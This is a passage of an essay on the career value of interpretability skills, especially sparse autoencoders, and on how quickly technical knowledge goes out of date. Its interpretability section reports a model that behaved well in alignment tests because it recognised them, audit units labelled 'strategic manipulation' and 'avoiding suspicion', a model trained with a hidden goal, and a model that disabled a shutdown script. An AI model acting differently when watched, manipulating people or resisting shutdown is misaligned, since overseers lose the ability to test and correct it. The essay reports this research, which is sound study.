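The second half of the study used real language models. The researchers trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to random, and compared them with normal SAEs. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the normal ones, on how well descriptions matched units. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to a model's knowledge.

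The mildest restriction, though, still left training room to find something useful. It let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, and a direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting point. The results show that the usual tests barely distinguish a fully trained SAE from a heavily handicapped one, not that trained SAEs contain nothing of value.

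This is worse for a specialist than a new rival method, because someone who spent 2024 lowering reconstruction error became good at a task whose connection to understanding models had always been uncertain.

### The case for continuing

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows beforehand which concept to look for, which could explain why they have produced both disappointing results and successes. In the failed tests, researchers chose a concept in advance and tried to detect it or make a model express it. Simple methods are good at both tasks. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, and a user can get a chatbot to talk about a bridge by asking it to.

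Their examples include work at Anthropic on a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, a unit for "rabbit" was active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and experiments that altered the activations supported the idea. To find this with a linear probe, a researcher would have had to guess the word "rabbit" first.

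An unreliable unit also does less damage in this kind of work. If an SAE leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract more clicks, the researcher can check this by labeling the headlines directly, without using the SAE again. In a monitoring system, a faulty unit would cause missed detections.

The distinction is useful, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known, and it doesn't fit all of them. Finding an unexpected quirk in a dataset is clearly discovering an unknown, yet Kantamneni and colleagues could also do it with ordinary probes. SAEs made it easier, which is a real but smaller advantage. Researchers also disagree about how much discovery matters. In his discussion with the DeepMind team, Marks guessed that only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated.

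Practice since then has been mixed. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly behaved in its alignment tests, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When its researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, bad behaviour reappeared about 8 per cent of the time. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the case to argue for trying simple methods first. The DeepMind team says it would have expected SAEs to make this sort of task easier.

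Yet Anthropic used SAEs in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model and looked for units that influenced the model's behaviour. The labels on these units included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels are interpretations and need checking in the way Peng and colleagues describe. Still, this was exploratory work on a model whose faults nobody could list in advance, and it gave SAE specialists a direct part in a release assessment a year after the method had supposedly become outdated.

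DeepMind's team did not abandon SAEs either. In December 2025 it released a large new set for all ten models in the Gemma 3 family. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that they did so in response to a "surge" of work that used SAEs to study how models produce complex behaviour. All six had co-written the critical report in March.

### What the experts kept

In March 2025 the DeepMind team named three topics it would explore next: comparing models, studying deliberately flawed models, and interpreting reasoning models. The table sorts an SAE specialist's skills by how useful they were in the work that followed. The sorting is a judgement based on the researchers' accounts.

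| Skill | Use after the change of priorities |
|---|---|
| Lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity | Little, because the team no longer considers it a good measure of progress |
| Keeping SAE training stable and its units active | New SAE releases and some tools for comparing models |
| Judging whether a unit's label is right | Audits and checking datasets |
| Extracting and altering activations | Probes, steering and comparing models |
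| Testing rival explanations of strange behaviour | Flawed models and reasoning models |
| Building strong, simple baselines | All three topics |

SAE-specific knowledge remained most useful in research that compares models. This research looks at what changes inside a model when developers train it further, for example whether safety training has altered its goals or only its outward behavior. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained on two or more models at once to see which concepts the models share. Someone who could train an SAE already knew most of what a crosscoder requires. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Model diffing* entry estimates that the area has 10 to 30 full-time staff, and it names Nanda as well as Bricken, who led Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper.

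Deliberately flawed models, or "model organisms", let researchers check their findings against a known answer. In one exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers to find it. SAEs helped, so experience in interpreting their units was useful. The DeepMind team cautions that the investigators also had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, which made parts of the exercise resemble a clever text search.

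With reasoning models, the team sometimes needed no SAE skill. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions about finishing its task had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time. The team sees little difference between planning such an edit and planning an experiment on activations, since both require thinking of other explanations and ruling them out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that a researcher can now have a large impact much more easily by working on reasoning models than on SAEs, because fewer people have explored reasoning models.

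Other SAE researchers moved to more closely related work. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the Cunningham paper, switched with his group to weight decomposition. agarriga describes this as similar to an SAE, except that it breaks down a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, rather than its activations. The group left SAEs because knowing the method well had led them to doubt the theoretical account of concepts on which it depends.

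Much of the criticism also came from people who had worked on SAEs. Korznikov had designed an SAE variant before testing whether SAEs beat random baselines, and the DeepMind researchers had published some of the most widely used SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win. Promising early results repeatedly misled them, and they said the experience taught them the importance of strong baselines. Their knowledge of SAEs was still valuable when the method did badly, because they knew how to test it fairly.

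Even some of the narrowest technical work stayed in use. The March report included a modified training penalty to suppress units that were active too often and had no clear meaning, but left open whether it was an improvement. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team used a penalty of this kind to train the new SAEs nine months later.

These accounts are limited as evidence about careers. The DeepMind team lists transferable skills in an essay that urges other researchers to follow its example, and the team's members kept their jobs, colleagues and computing power when they changed topic. They also concede that a scientific mindset is "hardly unique to interpretability" and that the field may attract people who already have one. If so, they had that skill before they worked on SAEs.

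Nobody seems to have measured what happened to SAE researchers' careers. A study could track the later jobs and papers of everyone who published on SAEs in 2023 and 2024, and compare them with those of people who had worked on probes or on several methods. Without such a study, a doctoral student who was halfway through a thesis on SAE design in March 2025, with a supervisor and a funder who expected it to be finished, has little evidence to guide them.

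## Does technical knowledge have a half-life?

Some SAE skills lost much of their value within two years, while others moved easily to new work. Writers on professional training often put losses like these into one number, the half-life of knowledge: the time after which half of what someone knows is out of date or no longer used. They borrowed the term from physics, where it means the time in which half the atoms of a radioactive substance decay. If knowledge behaved the same way, the share still useful after t years would be

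remaining share = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. With a half-life of ten years, 81 per cent would remain after three years, half after ten and a quarter after twenty.

The formula assumes that the same fraction of knowledge goes out of date every year. This works for atoms because an old atom is as likely to decay as a new one. But a fact about a software library is likely to go out of date much sooner than a theorem in statistics, so there is no similar reason to expect the fraction to stay constant. The formula also leaves out learning, which can make a person more capable every year even as their original training goes out of date.

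### The early estimates

Estimates of the half-life of technical knowledge circulated before anyone had a good way to measure it. In 1963, Time magazine reported that "by one estimate" new engineering graduates had a half-life of about ten years. It said that half of what the graduates knew would be obsolete by 1973, and that only half of what they would need to know was available to them yet. These are different quantities. If everything a graduate knew stayed correct but the field doubled in size, the graduate would still have only half of what the job required. Alignment researchers were in this second position in 2025, when emergent misalignment gave them a new subject to learn, although little of what they already knew had become false.

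A document from UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, also gave an estimate of ten years. Ferdinand (1966) complained that employers had rushed to set up programmes against obsolescence before anyone had established how much of it there was. His essay drew largely on twenty interviews with technical staff at ten laboratories. The interviews helped him describe types of obsolescence but could not establish a rate.

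In "On the Obsolescence and Retraining of Engineering Personnel" (1969), S. B. Zelikoff compared engineering schools' catalogues from different years and calculated how many of the older courses had disappeared. Replying in the same journal, Boynton (*Letters to the Editor*, 1969) put the loss at about 10 per cent a year soon after graduation. If each year's loss is 10 per cent of what remains, the half-life is 6.6 years. If it is 10 per cent of the original amount, half is gone after five years.

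Zelikoff's method measures what schools teach, which is only loosely connected to what engineers use. A department may merge a course with another, or drop it because its lecturer retired. A course on vacuum tubes could disappear while much of its circuit theory survived in a new course on transistors.

Samuel Dubin, a psychologist, applied the idea to competence in a 1972 article, "Obsolescence or Lifelong Education". He defined the half-life as the time it takes for new developments to leave professionals about half as competent to meet the demands of their work as they were at graduation. He estimated it at 10 to 12 years for psychologists. Dubin had not tested the same people at graduation and again 10 to 12 years later, and it is unclear what half of someone's competence would be. A surgeon with half the competence might be able to perform half as many kinds of operation, or perform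 all of them less well.

*The Diminishing Durability of Knowledge in Professional Psychology* used a Delphi poll, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. The experts expected the half-life of knowledge in their profession to fall from nearly 9 years to just over 7 within a decade. Their estimates for individual areas ranged from 3.3 years in psychopharmacology to 19 in psychoanalytic psychology. These are opinions, but the nearly sixfold difference within one profession suggests that a single half-life for "AI research" would mislead most people who used it.

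Other writers soon treated the estimates as facts. *Educational Obsolescence*, a 1970 editorial in *Science*, compared an education in a fast-moving field to a car that needs replacing after five to seven years. *A New Look at Continuing Education* (1975) gave biomedical knowledge a half-life of about five years. In a 1971 newspaper article, *Working world's obsolescence*, the management scholar Elmer Burack said that a 1960 engineering graduate's knowledge had a half-life of four to seven years and would be obsolete in eight to 14. The second range is twice the first, as though the remaining half of the knowledge would become obsolete in the same time as the first half. Under the formula, a quarter would still be useful after two half-lives.

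Current figures are no better sourced. "Reskilling in the Age of AI", a 2023 article in *Harvard Business Review*, puts the average half-life of skills at less than five years, and as little as two and a half in some technology fields. In *Knowledge Half-Life*, the blogger aspiringgeneralist attributes a range of 2.5 to 7 years for engineering to a 2002 statement by the president of the US National Academy of Engineering. Neither figure seems to rest on a published measurement, so both are a poor basis for a newcomer to alignment to plan around.

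### Engineers' ratings and age

In "Accelerating Obsolescence of Older Engineers" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1971), Gene Dalton and Paul Thompson compared the performance ratings of engineers of different ages. Their *Factors Affecting Quality Performance of Professional Engineers* (1990) reports that performance declined with age after 35, although some older engineers remained high performers throughout their careers.

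Managers rate how well engineers do their jobs compared with colleagues, so a falling rating doesn't measure the half-life of an engineer's knowledge. Comparing older and younger engineers also mixes the effects of age with those of generation. An engineer who was 55 in 1971 had trained before the transistor existed, so that group's low ratings might not recur among people who trained later.

Promotion complicates the ratings too. Boynton pointed out that in most engineering organizations, engineers could match a manager's pay and promotions only by becoming managers. Zelikoff had taken engineers' interest in management courses as a sign that they felt obsolete, but Boynton thought it showed that they understood what their employers rewarded. If the best engineers leave for management, the average rating of those who stay falls even when nobody's skill has declined. For example, if ten engineers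 have an average rating of 6 and two rated 9 move into management, the other eight average 5.25.

Later reviews found that age has little effect on job performance overall. Sparrow (1986), in *Job performance among older workers*, concluded from several well-designed studies that age often has no real influence, and that experience often offsets any effect it does have. SHRM-SIOP's *Engaging and Retaining Mature Workers*, which summarizes hundreds of studies, reports no relationship between age and either creativity or core task performance. Most of the jobs covered change more slowly than engineering. Sparrow considered training important for keeping age differences small in technical jobs that need continually updated knowledge, which suggests that failing to update knowledge does more harm than age itself.

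A test of knowledge gives more direct evidence. In 1972, 2,394 American psychiatrists took a closed-book examination at home. *Results of the 1972 APA Self-Assessment Program* reports that scores fell gradually with years since training, more noticeably on multiple-choice questions than on problems about managing a patient. Older psychiatrists may have forgotten some answers and never learned others, so the examination does not separate forgetting from obsolescence. But if alignment research is similar, a researcher's judgement about experiments should outlast their memory of particular results.

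### Why citations give another answer

Scholars who study citations usually call a paper obsolete when other researchers stop citing it. In 1982 the economist John McDowell used how fast citations decline with age to estimate how quickly knowledge goes out of date in different academic fields, and therefore how much a researcher would lose by interrupting a career. He found that citations declined faster in physics and chemistry than in history and English.

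But people can also stop citing a paper because its ideas have become common knowledge. Few people who use calculus cite Newton. If RLHF became so familiar that nobody cited the 2017 paper on human preferences, the paper's citations would fall while knowledge of the method stayed useful.

Growth in the number of papers causes another error. *Does Physics Literature Obsolesce?* criticizes studies that measure the ages of the papers cited in a single year, because earlier years produced fewer papers to cite. Suppose papers did not age, so that every past paper was equally likely to be cited. If the number of papers published grew by 20 per cent a year, as Arb Research's compilers think it has in alignment research, half of all citations would still go to papers less than 3.8 years old. With growth of 5 per cent a year, the figure would be about 14 years. Someone could easily mistake either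 number for a half-life of knowledge.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by following papers forward from publication. *Attention decay in science* (abstract in infoDOCKET's *New Research Article*, 2015) does this across several disciplines. Citations to a typical paper rose for a few years, peaked and then fell rapidly, usually in a roughly exponential way, as the half-life formula requires. The decline has become faster over the years, but when the researchers measured time by the number of papers published since, instead of in years, its rate was nearly the same in every period. So scholars' attention moves on faster mainly because more papers are being published.

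In the mid-2010s, half the citations to scholarly journals went to articles less than 6.5 years old, and that age was rising by about 0.13 years annually. Authors were citing older work even though the typical new paper lost attention sooner than before. Neither figure measures how quickly a researcher's knowledge stops being useful.

Even a perfect measure would be hard to reduce to one number, because different kinds of knowledge age at different speeds. Suppose half of a researcher's skills concern particular tools and have a half-life of two years, while the other half concern problems and experimental design and have a half-life of 20. After 5.2 years, half of the total remains. Using 5.2 years as the half-life would predict that 7 per cent remains after 20 years, but 25 per cent would, nearly all of it from the slower half. These numbers are invented, but in any mixture of fast-aging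 and slow-aging knowledge, the rate of loss in the first few years overstates the later rate. Boynton's 10 per cent a year described just that early period.

### Skills in 22.7 million job adverts

The best recent data come from employers. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared 22.7 million online job adverts from 2007 and 2019. Burning Glass Technologies had collected the adverts from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites and converted their wording into a list of required skills. The list contained 15,003 skills, and an advert listed nine on average.

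Deming and Noray called a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in the 2019 adverts and either was absent from the 2007 adverts or had become 20 times as common since. They called a skill old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had since disappeared or become at most a fifth as common. They then compared adverts from the same employer, for the same narrowly defined occupation, in the same city, because a change in which firms advertised online could otherwise have looked like a change in the work.

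About 29 per cent of the 2019 adverts listed at least one new skill. In computing and mathematical jobs the share was 47 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent in education and law. Sixteen per cent of the 2007 adverts for computing and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

If we treat the other 84 per cent as what remains after 12 years, the formula gives a half-life of about 48 years. That is far too optimistic, since a skill had to lose four-fifths of its popularity to count as obsolete, and many useful skills never appear in adverts. On the other hand, an advert with one obsolete skill may list eight others that are still in demand. This calculation is no better than the claim of two and a half years, but it uses real data and gives a half-life almost twenty times as long.

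Computing jobs mostly changed by gaining requirements. The share of STEM adverts that listed machine learning or artificial intelligence skills rose from about 4 per cent to 20 per cent. Python, R and Apache Hadoop were among the fastest-growing software skills, while Adobe Flash, QuarkXPress and Solaris were among those that had become obsolete. Named software accounted for about a third of all the change. Software skills are also the ones adverts record best, because employers can name Python much more easily than they can describe the ability to recognise a result that is too good to be true.

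To compare occupations, Deming and Noray took each skill's share of adverts in 2007 and 2019, found the difference without regard to its direction, and added the differences together:

skill change = |change in skill 1's share| + |change in skill 2's share| + …

A skill that rises from 10 to 40 per cent of adverts adds 0.3 to an occupation's score, and so does one that falls from 40 to 10. The average score across all adverts is 3.01. Deming's *Online Appendix* (2020) gives 4.80 for computer occupations as a whole, 6.29 for web developers and 2.05 for university and college teachers. Computer and information research scientists, probably the closest category to alignment researchers, score 4.50. New requirements raise the score as much as lost ones do, so this high score does not mean that their old skills had become useless.

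In computing, mathematics, engineering and architecture, employers asked for a new skill in around 41 per cent of job adverts, both for beginners and for people with 12 or more years of experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29 per cent for beginners to 24 per cent for people with at least four years of experience.

### A race between learning and obsolescence

Deming and Noray combine these losses with learning on the job. In their model, a worker's pay in year t of a career is

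pay = w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here w is what the career pays per unit of skill, H is the skill the worker brings from university, and a is how much the worker learns each year. Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year, which workers have to learn from scratch. The middle part of the formula grows as the worker learns. The last part is another form of the half-life formula. The half-life is 13.5 years if 5 per cent of tasks are new each year, and 34 years if 2 per cent are.

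The table uses invented numbers to show how the two parts interact. Both workers start with 10 units of skill and learn one more each year. The fast-changing career pays 40 per cent more per unit.

| Year | Pay in a slow career (2% new tasks a year) | Pay in a fast career (5% new tasks a year) | Advantage of the fast career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 40% |
| 6 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 20% |
| 11 | 16.3 | 16.8 | 3% |

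The worker in the fast career learns as much as the other, but less of that knowledge stays useful. The worker's pay still rises, but it has nearly stopped growing by year 11. When economists say that fast change flattens earnings, they mean that experience adds less to a worker's pay because part of that experience applies to tasks that no longer exist.

The model also predicts that more able workers are more likely to leave fast-changing careers. Suppose a graduate's degree gave them a head start in a fast-changing career. For a slow learner, that head start remains a large part of what they have to offer, so they lose a lot by leaving. A fast learner soon learns so much at work that the degree matters less, and a career where knowledge lasts longer becomes more attractive. Deming and Noray also claim that the most able workers will always switch. Their May 2020 manuscript reaches that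 result by dropping the two careers' wage levels from the equation. With wages included, a fast-changing career can keep even these workers if it pays enough.

In the simple version of Deming and Noray's model, everything a worker learns on the job is equally useful in the next career. They report that their predictions also hold if only part of it carries over, but how much carries over matters a great deal to an individual. A researcher who has spent ten years on one method would find it much easier to leave if most of that experience were useful elsewhere.

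### Pay and departures

Deming and Noray tested the model on American census surveys from 2009 to 2017. Early in their careers, graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45 per cent more than graduates in other subjects, but by age 50 this premium was 33 per cent. The premium for business graduates fell from about 38 to 20 per cent. The premium for graduates in the natural and social sciences grew with age.

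*STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, in an earlier draft (Deming and Noray, 2018), shows the return to applied STEM degrees falling by more than half in the first ten years of working life. The 2020 version shows a fall of about a quarter by age 50, when computer science and engineering graduates still earn considerably more than most others. Their pay rises throughout, but more slowly than other graduates' pay.

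The loss depends more on the job than on the degree. People in STEM jobs who had studied something else began with a premium of nearly 40 per cent, which fell to 20 per cent within a decade. But computer science and engineering graduates who worked outside STEM gained ground on other graduates as they aged. What they had learned at university, or the ability that got them through it, kept its value outside the fastest-changing work.

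Many computer science and engineering graduates leave technical work as they get older. The share working in computing or engineering jobs was 59 per cent at age 26 and 41 per cent at age 50. Jobs in non-technical management account for almost all of the difference. Abler workers left sooner. Deming and Noray measured ability by scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a common proxy for academic aptitude. At 23, a person who scored one standard deviation above average was 4.9 percentage points more likely than an average scorer to work in a STEM job. By 34, the gap had shrunk to 1.6 points.

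Boynton's explanation from 1969 would fit these departures too. If companies pay managers more and promote their most capable engineers, able people will leave technical work even when their skills are current. Deming and Noray acknowledge that differences in career ladders surely explain part of the pattern. Their evidence on timing is harder to explain through promotion. Newspaper adverts suggest that STEM jobs changed unusually fast in the 1980s, as personal computers spread. Relative to what their ages would predict, STEM workers aged 23 to 26 had almost no pay advantage over older ones in the mid-1970s. The advantage rose to 18 per cent around 1980 and 24 per cent in the mid-1980s, then fell to 8 per cent in the late 1990s as change slowed. Rapid change seems to favour people who have just learned the new tools, which is encouraging for newcomers to alignment but less encouraging for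 their prospects ten years later.

### From adverts to alignment research

More recent figures cover jobs that AI affects, though they come from less careful sources. The *2025 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, from the consultancy PwC, reports that the skills employers ask for were changing 66 per cent faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. The more than 1,000 employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* expected, on average, that 39 per cent of workers' core skills would change or become outdated between 2025 and 2030. That would imply a half-life of about seven years if every one of those skills became worthless, but the figure includes skills that change and remain useful. The equivalent figure in the 2023 report was 44 per cent, so employers expected less disruption than they had two years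 before, while the job adverts PwC analysed pointed to faster change in exposed jobs.

Neither source measures research skill, and the adverts from 2007 and 2019 don't either. An advert for an alignment researcher might list PyTorch, a widely used software library for training models, and experience with reinforcement learning. It would be less likely to list the ability to choose a fair baseline, although SAE researchers found this useful in everything they did next. A count of advertised skills therefore covers mostly the tools layer and part of the method layer, where turnover is probably highest. Applying the turnover rate from such a count to knowledge of the problem or to general research skill would be a mistake.

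Losing demand for a skill may do little harm to a worker who can learn related ones. Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash, a tool for animation and interactive web pages. Deming and Noray cite a 2019 study by Horton and colleagues, who found that demand for Flash collapsed quickly but the programmers' wages did not suffer, because they soon learned other technical skills. Those programmers could choose from many employers who wanted closely related work. An alignment researcher whose method goes out of use may learn the next one just as quickly, but has far fewer employers to choose from.

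## Do specialists or generalists do better when a research field speeds up?

Teodoridis and colleagues found that specialist mathematicians gained on generalists once new results began to arrive faster. Deming and Noray found that experience adds less to pay in fast-changing jobs, which might seem to favour spreading one's effort over several areas instead. Whether specialists in alignment research should expect the same gain as the mathematicians depends on whether new results in their field build on what they know or make it useless.

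### Soviet mathematics reaches the West

Soviet and Western mathematicians worked largely apart for half a century. The Soviet government restricted travel, inspected letters and controlled where researchers could publish. Borjas and Doran show in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that the two communities developed different strengths. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 on statistics.

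These barriers fell around 1990. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how organized sets become disorganized. He asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. English translations of many Soviet papers already existed, but Americans seem to have read few of them. After 1990, the share of American citations going to Soviet work roughly tripled.

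Hardly any experts expected the Soviet system to collapse, so Western mathematicians had not chosen their subfields to prepare for it. This made the collapse a natural experiment, an event that no researcher arranged but that affected some people much more than others.

### How the comparison works

Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields before the collapse, while generalists were in the top tenth on the breadth index. To measure how much the collapse affected each person, the researchers ranked the subfields by the size of the Soviet contribution and calculated:

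exposure = p₁/1 + p₂/2 + … + p₃₃/33

Here p₁ is the share of a person's papers in the top-ranked subfield, integral equations, p₂ is the share in the next, Fourier analysis, and so on. Someone who wrote only about integral equations scores 1, and someone who split their papers evenly between the top two scores 0.75. The most exposed mathematicians count as working in "fast" areas and everyone else as working in "slow" ones.

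The main outcome is the number of papers weighted by citations. Each paper counts as one plus the citations it had received by 2014, so two papers with 10 and 20 citations together count as 32.

The study uses a triple-difference design, which makes three comparisons in turn:

1. It compares each person's output before and after the collapse, which removes lasting differences in ability.
2. It compares the change for specialists with the change for generalists, separately in fast and slow areas.
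3. It compares the gap in fast areas with the gap in slow areas. Anything that helped specialists equally in all of mathematics affects both gaps and cancels out.

Before the collapse, generalists had published about 1.6 times as many papers in the most-cited 5 per cent as specialists had. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 4,076 people, pairing each specialist with a generalist who had a similar publication record up to that point.

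### What happened to their output

The table gives the results for the full sample, after allowing for each group's earlier output.

| Comparison after the collapse | Papers | Papers weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists against generalists, slow areas | −8% | −22% |
| Improvement in specialists' relative position, fast areas against slow | +37% | +83% |
| Specialists against generalists, fast areas | +26% | +43% |
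| Generalists in fast areas against generalists in slow areas | −23% | −37% |
| Specialists in fast areas against specialists in slow areas | +5% (may be chance) | +16% |

In slow areas, specialists fell 22 per cent behind generalists. The 83 per cent is how much better specialists did, relative to generalists, in fast areas than in slow ones, so it is larger than their lead in fast areas. Multiplying the two effects (1.83 × 0.78 = 1.43) puts that lead at about 43 per cent. The same calculation for the matched pairs gives about 71 per cent.

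These estimates are imprecise. The standard error for the 83 per cent estimate implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 23 to 174 per cent. Their direction is more certain than their size, because the pattern also appeared when the researchers used other cut-offs for specialists and generalists, and continuous measures of specialization and exposure. They also found no sign that the gaps began before the collapse.

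If Soviet results helped everyone, specialists in fast areas may have gained more than the generalists there because all their work was in one subfield, which exposed them to more of those results. But that would not explain why generalists in fast areas did worse than generalists in slow ones.

### Why depth helped

Teodoridis and colleagues treat new ideas as combinations of existing ones. When few new results arrive, specialists gradually use up the good combinations within their subfield, while generalists can still bring in ideas from elsewhere. When many arrive, specialists can see which gaps they fill and absorb them sooner than generalists, who have to keep up with several subfields at once.

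When new results arrive, a specialist could have many more new combinations to try than a generalist. Suppose a subfield has 20 known results, and a specialist who knows them all has already tried the promising combinations among their 190 pairs. If the specialist then learns ten new results, there are 245 new pairs to try, of which 200 join an old result to a new one and 45 join two new ones. A generalist who knew five of the old results and has time to learn five of the new ones gets only 35 new pairs.

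If that generalist also knows five results in each of three other subfields, they can form 150 pairs across subfields. These pairs are valuable when the specialist has run out of ideas, but much less valuable when the specialist has 245 new pairs to explore. Most pairs lead nowhere for either researcher, and the specialist is better placed to tell which ones are useful.

Collaboration may have widened the gap. In slow areas, specialists' number of collaborators fell by about 10 per cent relative to generalists'. In fast areas, specialists' relative position was about 53 per cent better than in slow areas, leaving them nearly 40 per cent ahead of generalists. Teodoridis and colleagues interpret this as competition for good collaborators, who were scarce and preferred whoever had the more useful skills.

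Collaboration could also be a result of success, since people who write more papers usually have more co-authors. That probably does not explain all of the change, because specialists' number of collaborators rose more, relative to generalists, than their number of papers did.

### When people arrive along with ideas

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated and competed with Western mathematicians for jobs. To check whether this competition explained their results, Teodoridis and colleagues looked separately at authors in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. They found the same differences between specialists and generalists there.

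This makes competition for jobs an unlikely explanation but does not rule out competition for journal space. Borjas and Doran point out that mathematicians in a country with few émigrés could still have had to compete with Soviet authors for publication.

Borjas and Doran studied 29,392 mathematicians who worked mainly in the United States and found that the influx of Soviet mathematicians hurt those whose research resembled Soviet research. By one measure, a mathematician whose mix of subfields fully matched the Soviet mix published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose mix was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, about a third of the average mathematician's output. By another measure of overlap, the loss in papers was much smaller and may have been due to chance, but citations fell clearly on every measure.

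The newcomers were strong competitors. The 336 who moved to the United States published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about seven for the Americans already there. They had also typically published in five or six fields, compared with two for Americans. People who write more papers have more chances to publish in several fields, so these figures do not show that breadth made the newcomers productive.

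The studies make different comparisons, which partly explains how specialists in fast areas could do well while American mathematicians working on similar subjects did badly. Borjas and Doran's estimate combines specialists and generalists, so specialists could have outperformed generalists even though the average fell.

That cannot explain why Teodoridis and colleagues found that specialists in fast areas did 16 per cent better than specialists in slow ones. The two studies may have reached different results because they sampled different people. Teodoridis and colleagues studied people in many countries, all with at least four papers in the 1980s. Borjas and Doran included Americans with a single paper, who may have been more likely to lose their jobs or stop publishing. Borjas and Doran found that less successful mathematicians became much more likely to leave research.

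*Cognitive Mobility*, another study of the influx, found that American mathematicians moved away from fields that received many émigrés. Specializing in a fast-moving field may therefore be better than being a generalist there, but worse than working in a less crowded field. This matters in alignment research because a popular method can attract many new researchers as well as new results. For example, SAE specialists had far more findings to build on in 2024 than in 2023, but far more people were also trying to build on them.

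### Change that adds and change that replaces

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Creating, Fast and Slow*, one of the mathematics study's authors advises managers to assess honestly how much their field has changed. An alignment researcher also needs to know what kind of change it was.

The Soviet results mostly added to what Western specialists knew. A new theorem about integral equations did not make the old theorems false, and people who knew the old ones could understand and use the new one sooner. Other changes replace existing knowledge by showing that its assumptions were wrong or by providing an easier way to do the same job. A specialist may then have to give up much of what made them productive.

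Teodoridis and colleagues recognize this limit, noting that specialists may lose their advantage in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a scientific revolution, when discoveries challenge the foundations of a field. Their example is Einstein's physics, which challenged many Newtonian assumptions. Kuhn thought specialists were likely to resist such changes, and the habits that normally help them solve problems may stop working.

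The distinction also helps explain why experience could lose value in the job market while specialists gained in mathematics. In Deming and Noray's model, new tasks replace old ones, but the mathematicians could still use their old theorems alongside the new ones. Deming and Noray also compared experienced workers with beginners, whereas everyone in the mathematics study had experience.

### Machine learning after 2012

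Machine learning is a closer comparison to alignment research. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, recognized what was in images far better than earlier systems. Over the following years, similar networks displaced many of the statistical methods that machine learning specialists had been using. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012.

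The study measured persistence by comparing the text of a researcher's papers from one year with that of their earlier papers, on a scale from 0 to 100. It measured impact by how each paper's citations ranked among papers from the same conference and year. The model compares each researcher with themselves in different years and adjusts for the number and standing of their co-authors.

Before 2013, persistence had almost no relationship with impact. Afterwards, each ten-point increase in persistence went with a fall of about 1.8 percentile points in impact. But in both periods, people who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers, so someone who judged their progress by paper count could have missed the fall in impact.

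Researchers' impact rose most from one year to the next when 25 to 50 per cent of their new work overlapped with their earlier work, not when they changed everything. This suggests that some old knowledge stayed useful, though the figure comes from a simple comparison without the same adjustments as the main model.

Bao and Li measured persistence, which differs from specialization because a specialist can leave one narrow topic for another and a generalist can work on the same five topics for 20 years. The study therefore shows a disadvantage of continuing with earlier work during a major change, but it does not show that generalists did better.

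Researchers also chose whether to change direction, and those who changed may have had better information or been able to learn faster that year. Bao and Li add that fashionable topics can attract citations regardless of quality, so the fall in impact may partly reflect fashion. People who stopped publishing at the two conferences also drop out of the yearly comparisons, and the change may have hurt them most.

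Flexibility is not always the best strategy when a field changes, because specialists in the method that takes over can benefit greatly. The researchers behind AlexNet, for example, had kept working on neural networks when many colleagues considered them impractical, and their persistence led to great success. But it is hard to know beforehand which method will take over.

### Which kind of change does alignment research have?

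Alignment research has had changes that add to researchers' skills and changes that replace them, and one event can do both to different people. The table sorts several recent changes by their effect on particular skills. The sorting is a judgement based on how researchers used those skills afterwards.

| Change | Skills it added to | Skills it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization (2023) | Collecting and checking human comparisons | Tuning PPO, for teams that adopted the simpler method |
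| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (from 2024) | Running large reinforcement learning jobs; designing tests that models cannot cheat | Collecting human comparisons for the same tasks |
| Models that reason in text before answering (2024) | Studying whether written reasoning reflects what a model computes | Few |
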